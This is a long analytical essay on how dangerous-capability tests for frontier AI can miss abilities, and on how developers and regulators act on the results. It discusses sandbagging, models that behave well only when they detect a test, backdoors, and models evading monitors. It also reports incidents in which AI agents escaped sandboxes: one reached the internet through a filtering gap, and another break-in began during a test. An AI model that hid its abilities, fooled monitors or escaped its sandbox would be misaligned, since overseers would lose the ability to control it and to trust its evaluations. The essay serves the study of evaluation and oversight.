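A test that finds no dangerous capability is less reassuring for a stronger model, because the testers already had more reason to expect the capability. A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability, and two independent tests would each miss it 30% of the time. If neither test finds it, the chance falls to about 2%. But if both tests use the same poor scaffold, the second may add almost nothing.

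Tests can miss most of what a model can do, and testers rarely know how much they have missed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one type of memory flaw. With better software around the model, a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

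### From failed tasks to a claim of safety

When tests find no dangerous capability, developers often make an *inability argument*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. They reason that if the model fails tasks easier than the harmful one, it can't do the harmful one either.

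In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how test results could support an argument that a model doesn't give hackers dangerous help. They start from a specific threat, such as a technical person without security training who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure. They choose the threats that demand the least skill, on the grounds that a model that can't help with these probably can't help with harder ones. They use capture-the-flag tasks as a proxy for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The argument succeeds if the model can't raise this person's score to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

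Goemans and colleagues attach *defeaters* to the argument, meaning specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. The main premises and their weak points are:

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The developer has identified the relevant threats. | Governments keep some attack methods secret, and nobody can list entirely new ones in advance. |
| Failure on the test tasks implies failure in a real attack. | Real attacks may combine skills in ways the tasks don't, and a developer under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly. |
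| The danger mark is in the right place. | Setting it requires data on how people perform, and volunteers lack a real attacker's motives and constraints. |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability. | Attackers may have better tools, or private data for fine-tuning. |
| The model did not underperform deliberately. | Fine-tuning may not restore the ability if the demonstrations are poor or don't suit the model. |
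| The developer will notice and stop new kinds of attack after release. | Harm may come faster than the response, and withdrawing a model is expensive. |

The second premise has another problem, because tasks that are easier for people aren't always easier for models. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the challenges Irregular rated Hard than of those it rated Medium. A model could therefore fail the supposedly easier task and still manage the harmful one. The argument is stronger when the test task is part of the attack, since the attack can't be completed without it. Even then, an attacker might supply the part the model can't do or find a way around it.

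An argument that depends on many premises is less certain than any one of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-component fragment of the hacking argument. If all seven components must hold and their errors are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion is only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% on claims that depend on judgments about the future, and a full safety case would have many more than seven components.

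Separate arguments for the same conclusion could strengthen the case for it. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is only 4%. In practice, the arguments may share a weakness. For example, a low benchmark score and a failed simulated attack look like two separate arguments, but poor elicitation could explain both.

Developers can no longer argue that the strongest models are safe because they are unable to hack. In AISI's tests, two of these models took over a hardened network in every completed run, so developers now have to rely on safeguards and on evidence about the models' behaviour. They can still argue from inability for automated AI research, because METR judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't do all of that work.

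### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of AI companies' safety plans. They argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. These bounds cover only capability, while risk also depends on safeguards and on who can use the model.

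Barnett and Thiergart's conclusions depend on the kind of risk. For misuse, tests of an existing model could work in principle, because evaluators need to find only the abilities that human attackers could elicit. Evaluators may have unfiltered models and permission to fine-tune, which attackers lack, but they lose that advantage if the model's weights leak or the developer publishes them. Evaluators can probably elicit more than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a well-funded state. Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem much worse for a misaligned model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit.

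Two years of further testing largely support the view that tests can't reliably set an upper bound on a model's capabilities. METR couldn't set one for Claude Mythos 5, even with some of its hardest software tasks. A tester who allowed fewer than 30 million tokens would have recorded only failures on AISI's 32-step attack.

Tests can provide strong evidence that a capability is absent, despite claims that they cannot. By Bayes' rule, a negative result from a test that misses the capability 5% of the time would reduce a 20% chance that the model has it to about 1%. If testers doubt that they elicited the model's full ability, they can also require a wide gap between its measured performance and the dangerous level. METR's low-risk conclusions about OpenAI's models in 2025 held up because of such a gap, although the length of tasks that models could complete grew faster than METR had expected.

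Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests can give reliable warning about future models. Developers look for *precursors*, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. But the gap between the two may be too short for the testing schedule, or a single advance may produce both at once. In hacking, the precursor did come first. A model took over AISI's weakly defended network months before others took over the hardened one, though AISI had expected a longer warning.

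Their claim about timing has held up best. They warned that testing a misaligned model after training may be too late, because the model could already cause harm during training and internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a test at OpenAI, was far from a catastrophe, but it happened in the way they described.

They said the field lacked even theoretical approaches to measuring what a model is inclined to do, which now seems too pessimistic. Researchers can now suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. This weakens their objection but does not remove it, because nobody has shown that the method catches every case.

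One recommendation is to set red lines well below the point where a model would be dangerous, and to stop development when a model crosses one until the developer can make a more principled case for safety. The size of this margin depends on how sensitive the tests are and how fast models improve.

### A model of missed thresholds

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how test sensitivity affects the chance of noticing that a threshold has been crossed. They place all dangers on one scale, *y*, from mild to severe. The most dangerous thing the current model can do is *y*ₜ, which testers can't observe. The tests' sensitivity at each level is *r*(*y*). The testers' estimate of *y*ₜ, written *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test has detected a danger. Bova and colleagues assume no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low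 but never too high.

If the danger threshold is *y*\* and the model has passed it, the chance that no test has detected the crossing is

P(missed) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrated from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

Only the tests between the threshold and the model's true level count. If sensitivity is a constant *k*, the formula becomes *e*^(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)), and the estimate settles at about 1/*k* below the true level.

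In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the chance that the crossing is still undetected when a model reaches level 10 is *e*^−2.5, or about 8%. If the evaluators run out of money for harder tests and sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to *e*^−(0.5 + 0.4), or about 41%. With a sensitivity of 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it, the chance is only about 9%. Very good tests just above the threshold can therefore compensate for poor ones further up.

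The chance of a miss exceeds 80% if the developer sets the threshold higher, in a range with little testing. A saturated test suite leaves such a range above its hardest task.

Bova and colleagues recommend that evaluators divide each period's limited budget between tests near the current estimate of models' capabilities and tests around a distant threshold. If evaluators fund only the first kind, they fall further behind as models improve, because the estimate is already too low. If they fund only the second, they can't see models approaching the threshold and may conclude that the danger is far off. Bova and colleagues also warn against delay, since evaluators who start late must reach the same sensitivity in less time and with less idea of where to aim their tests.

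The advice is sensible, but the percentages are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer the sensitivity of real tests from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. They also acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. For instance, hacking and biology don't fit on one scale, and a model that hides its abilities would make several tests fail together.

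### How far below danger to set the alarm

The testing schedule puts a minimum on the margin. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. If tests come every six months, ability grows between them by a factor of

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4.

A model just under the alarm level at one test could be 2.4 times as capable by the next. The alarm level must therefore be no higher than the danger level divided by 2.4. If the ability to complete 40-hour tasks were dangerous, a developer would have to act when models could complete tasks of about 17 hours.

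This leaves no time to respond. Let *T* be the time between tests, *R* the time needed to put protections in place, *d* the doubling time, and *e* the factor by which testers underestimate the model. The margin is then

margin = *e* × 2^((*T* + *R*)/*d*).

| Assumptions | Margin | Alarm level if 40-hour tasks are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every 6 months, 8-month doubling | 1.7 | 24 hours |
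| Tests every 6 months, 4.7-month doubling | 2.4 | 17 hours |
| As above, with 3 months to respond | 3.8 | 11 hours |
| As above, with a sevenfold underestimate | 26 | 1.5 hours |

The sevenfold underestimate comes from AISI's finding that a larger token budget raised the length of hacking tasks recent models could complete from 2 hours to 14. This underestimate affects the margin more than the testing schedule does. Testing every three months instead of six would reduce the last margin from 26 to about 17, while testing with the larger budget would reduce it to 3.8.

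The calculation assumes smooth growth at a known rate, but AISI's estimate had been eight months only three months earlier, and newer models then outpaced even the faster trend. Ability also rises in jumps with each new model, so developers should test every substantially stronger model rather than test on a fixed schedule. A wide margin also has a drawback, because an alarm set at 1.5 hours would have gone off long ago and developers would have had to protect models that posed little danger.

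### Formal limits of black-box testing

Several recent papers try to prove that testers can't learn some things from a model's outputs alone, however well they design their tests. Each result depends on assumptions about the model, and some of those assumptions are much more realistic than others.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves safely except when its input contains a trigger. The trigger is rare in tests but common in use. This need not involve deception: a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather may go to an owner who drives in snow every day. Let ε be the trigger's share of test inputs, δ its share of real inputs, and *L* the extra harm when it appears, on a scale from 0 to 1. For testers who draw *m* inputs at random, no method of estimating the risk can guarantee an average error below

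(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

Suppose that the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in 10% of real inputs, and always causes full harm (*L* = 1). After 10,000 tests, the testers still have a 90% chance of never having seen it. They can't reliably tell a model with a 10% failure rate from one that never fails, and by the formula they cannot guarantee an error below about 2.3 percentage points. They need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound.

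Real testers follow up on suspicious answers rather than drawing inputs at random. Srivastava has a second bound for testers who choose each input based on earlier results. With the same ε and number of tests, this bound is far smaller, about two in a million, because the trigger in that proof is as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava needs cryptography to make a trigger common in use but still hidden from such testers. Someone builds a lock into the model and keeps the key, and no tester with realistic computing power can find an input that opens it. This matters for deliberate sabotage, such as an insider planting a backdoor. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

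*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) discusses deliberate imitation. Testers can grade only the distinctions they can see. A judge that reads only the final answers to maths problems, for example, can't tell whether a model also noticed the errors in the reasoning. A model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws could, in principle, copy the weaker model's answers exactly, and no test of its outputs could then tell the two apart.

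The proof shows only that such a copy exists. To produce it, a real model would need information about how the weaker one answers every question and the ability to compute the same answers. Imperfect copies can leave traces. The theorem also covers only a fixed model, while testers with enough access can change the model. Mahran cites experiments by Tice and colleagues in which adding random noise to the values inside models raised the scores of those instructed to underperform, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise apparently disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the models' ability to answer correctly.

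Mahran draws two practical lessons from the theory. First, a detector that treats surprising failures as signs of concealment may flag genuinely weak models and miss one that imitates weakness well, so researchers should also test it on genuinely weak models. Second, an extra monitor helps only if it can detect something the others miss. A model writes both its reasoning and its answer, so a log that the model can't alter adds more than a second reading of the same text.

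*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a similar result about alignment for models that respond to signs of being tested. Good behaviour in a finite set of tests can't distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only when it detects a test, because both would produce the same results. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to show that ordinary training can produce this pattern. The model complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and less consistently when the signal was only implied. The experiment shows that the pattern is possible, but one small model trained for the purpose doesn't establish how common it is.

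If a dangerous model recognises every test and behaves well in it, the tests have a miss rate of 100%. By Bayes' rule, a clean result then gives testers no reason to change their estimate of the danger. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators should ask what a model that understood its situation would do in each test, and use game theory to check safety cases that rely on the results.

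These theorems matter less when the threat is a novice seeking help with a pathogen, because the model usually has no incentive to underperform and poor elicitation is the likelier source of error. They matter more for loss of control. Frontier models already recognise many tests, and some behave better when they do. They do this imperfectly, so current tests still catch misbehaviour. The proofs describe a limit that models may be approaching, and Santos-Grueiro states that behavioural tests remain informative below that limit.

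### Why imperfect tests can still help

Defenders of testing reply that decisions seldom need proof. Goemans and colleagues concede that some claims in their template may be false. But they expect even an imperfect safety case to make developers reason more carefully, because they have to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. Critics can then say which assumption they reject.

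Instead of searching for an absolute upper bound, developers can also compare a new model with one they have already judged safe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the new model can be about as capable as the old one if it will share the safeguards that made the old one safe. The comparison still holds if testers underestimate both models equally. This argument works well for minor updates but is weaker at the frontier, where there may be no stronger model to compare with and where testers with small budgets underestimate newer models more than older ones.

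Whether a test improves decisions depends on what the developer would have done without it. In the first example, 200 of the 1,000 models are dangerous. If the developer would otherwise have released them all without protections, the test that misses 30% of dangerous models reduces the number of unprotected dangerous models from 200 to 60. Even the test that misses 80% reduces it to 160. But if the developer would otherwise have protected every model but drops the protections after a clean result, the better test increases the number of unprotected dangerous models from zero to 60. Barnett and Thiergart's warning about a false sense of security applies to the second case.

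The size of the possible harm determines when a clean result should change the decision about whether to use protections. Protections are worth having if the chance of danger is greater than their cost divided by the harm they would prevent. If they cost a tenth as much as that harm, they are worthwhile when the chance is above 10%. A clean result on the better test lowers the chance from 20% to 7% and so changes the decision, but one on the weaker test lowers it only to 17% and does not. For a catastrophe, protections might cost less than a hundredth of the harm, and neither clean result would then justify leaving them off. A positive result could still persuade a developer who had not planned to use them.

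## What developers and governments do with the results

Companies have documented two decisions based on dangerous-capability tests especially well: Anthropic's extra protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Each company first acted when it could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting for proof that the model had it.

### Claude Opus 4

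When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it added protections it had not used for any earlier model. Its policy required them once a model reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established whether Opus 4 crossed this threshold. It had ruled out that possibility for every earlier model, but could not do so for Opus 4 because the model had more knowledge of such weapons than its predecessors and had helped people write better attack plans in Anthropic's uplift trial.

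Anthropic ran filters that check conversations as they happen and block help with these weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal, such as limits on how fast data can leave its servers. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, on the same day without the extra protections because it could still rule out that Sonnet 4 had reached the threshold.

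The Opus 4 decision is good evidence that a test can change what a company does, but weaker evidence that a company would accept a large loss because of one. This is because Anthropic had prepared the protections in advance and released the model with them. About a week earlier, it had also narrowed its security standard so that the protections no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

### GPT-6 Astra

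A model reaches the Critical cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests on the unreleased Astra model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every agent that used the model, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra.

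By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer as soon as its hardened browser opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 28 days after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. The UK institute's Zero Energy results, which support the rating, appeared three months later.

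Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work. It also set up monitors that read the reasoning and actions of customers' agents and stop activity that looks unauthorised.

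The monitors are the part of this defence most open to doubt. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers ask it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI relies mainly on the model's training to prevent misbehaviour, but the monitors are there for cases in which training fails.

### Whether the rules changed

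OpenAI kept the same definition of Critical between August and September, but it had changed the consequences of a high rating since the first version of the framework.

| Version | Condition for release | Condition for further development |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Risk remaining after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Risk remaining after safeguards is "high" or lower |
| April 2025 | At High capability or above, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | At Critical capability, safeguards must do so during development too |

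Fortune (2025) described the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a loosening, because OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk. The 2023 rule counted the risk left after safeguards, so a very capable model with excellent safeguards could already have qualified, and the change is smaller than it sounds. But the 2023 rule set a limit on that remaining risk, while the newer one lets OpenAI judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. Fortune also reported that the company would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

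Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI must pause development when a model reaches Critical. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework committed the company to pausing so that it had time to work out protections. The framework's own summary calls for safeguards during development. On that reading, development can continue if adequate safeguards are already in place, which is how OpenAI acted in August.

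### Two pauses in training

OpenAI's first pause seems to have followed an incident rather than a test result. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates its start to late July, after the break-in at Hugging Face and before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It did not describe the pause until 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August.

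In the meantime, OpenAI had isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated systems that investigate more slowly and thoroughly. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore act for about an hour before anyone stopped it, whereas in July OpenAI took a week to learn of the break-in.

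These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent was practising searches on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

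Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The September pause is probably the stronger evidence that OpenAI will make sacrifices for safety, because the agent had only queried a chatbot, as far as OpenAI reported, and the company stopped far more than the run involved. Kahn adds that Transluce, an outside research group, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

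### Reviews before training and internal use

Until 2026, most reviews of capability and safeguards took place shortly before release. OpenAI now also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or program must first notice the problem.

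For training itself, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 28 September. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, gives the main provisions:

- A colleague outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
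- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

The dissenting report is a sensible response to the September failure, because a colleague assigned to attack the argument might have asked how sure the team was about the internet filter. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

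### Anthropic's policy since 2023

In its first scaling policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could put the required protections in place. The pause would last until the protections caught up, and the promise did not depend on what competitors did.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the protections for the most dangerous capability levels are now recommendations for the industry, so Anthropic no longer promises to stop whenever it lacks them. It still expects to delay a model in some cases, mainly if it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Unlike the 2023 text, the new policy also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, submit some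 of those reports to outside reviewers, and keep a public list of its safety goals.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one company stops alone, it may leave the frontier to less careful developers. It also found that tests often don't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, as happened with Opus 4. Both points are reasonable, but the first was just as true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023.

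### Learning from experience, or moving the line

Defenders of such revisions say that companies wrote the first policies before anyone had seen a model near the thresholds. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document." Some updates have made the rules stricter. Before the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

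Critics object that companies tend to relax a rule just before it would constrain them. OpenAI changed its release rule in April 2025 and announced in June that its models were approaching the High level in biology. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before first having to meet it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, just as Astra approached the top of the scale. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* also criticises OpenAI for dropping some risk areas in 2025 and publishing an incomplete list of its changes.

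The timing of the changes alone can't show whether companies were learning from experience or giving in to commercial pressure, because companies also learn most about a rule's flaws when they are about to apply it. The kinds of changes they made are more informative. They have mostly added monitoring, reports and reviews, which cost money but let work continue, while weakening commitments that could have kept a model off the market. This pattern fits companies learning from experience under strong commercial pressure, so both explanations are partly right.

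### An independent assessment of the policies

Outsiders can at least compare what the policies commit companies to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it provides a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning behind the score and suggestions for improvement.

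Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group:

| Area | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
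| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance had the widest gap between the median and the best practice. Companies could close much of this gap without advances in AI research, because other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Yet seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

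No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, and use "may consider" for important steps such as a pause. METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development and nine with conditions for halting deployment. If only the company judges whether such a condition has been met, outsiders will find it hard to show that it broke its promise.

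The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, so a careless company that promises a lot could outscore a careful one with a short policy. Stelling and colleagues took their benchmark from an earlier paper led by one of them, and another group might weight the criteria differently. The ranking is therefore less informative than the gaps that nearly all the companies share. The assessment also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's 2026 changes.

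### What limits outside evaluators

Outside testing could make up for some of this vagueness, but evaluators generally need a company's consent to test its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both going through a voluntary US federal review before release in August 2026, but the details were unpublished.

Time for testing is often short as well. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time for safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness there, responded that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". Automation makes benchmarks much faster to run, but it does little to speed up a laboratory trial with novices, or the work of an evaluator who has to learn how a new model behaves before choosing the right test.

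Testing also costs more as models become more dangerous, because an evaluator now needs isolated computers and constant monitoring to run a hacking test safely. OpenAI has promised its partners a list of recommended controls, but it found similar work on its own systems costly and slow. A small nonprofit will find it harder still. If only governments and developers can afford such tests, there will be fewer independent opinions. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public bodies that can test models before release.

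### What public rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and they can show they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must divide each risk into measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level "that has not been reached by the model", as METR quotes the code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, so on its own it would no longer meet this requirement for cyberattacks.

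The code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The code doesn't require the forecasts to be accurate, which would be hard to require given how far expert timelines have moved within a single year, but regulators can check them later. Signatories must also run lighter tests at set points during a model's development, and bring in qualified independent evaluators unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

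California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. This gives companies some reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules, but still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. Regulation led OpenAI to cover harmful manipulation in the new document, a year after it had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

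The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. Because the companies hire the auditors, the auditors will depend on them much as today's evaluators do.

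### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants much of this to be compulsory, though he opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading developers. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

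The 60-day waiting period would apply before heavy internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's incidents occurred, and would give evaluators far more time than the days or weeks they usually get. But it is only slightly longer than the eight weeks of laboratory work in Active Site's trial with novices, which also needed time for recruitment and analysis.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators, but a smaller competitor might not, and rules written around Anthropic's present methods would suit Anthropic. The objection has some force because the companies would also have much of the expertise a new regulator needed.

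However, the proposal covers only frontier developers, so most small companies would be exempt, and the waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company was ahead. Anthropic's interest in the rules is a good reason to examine who would set the tests, appoint the evaluators and decide which companies count as frontier developers, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary. The charge of regulatory capture would be much weaker if Congress left those choices to an agency with its own testers and budget than if it left them to the companies.
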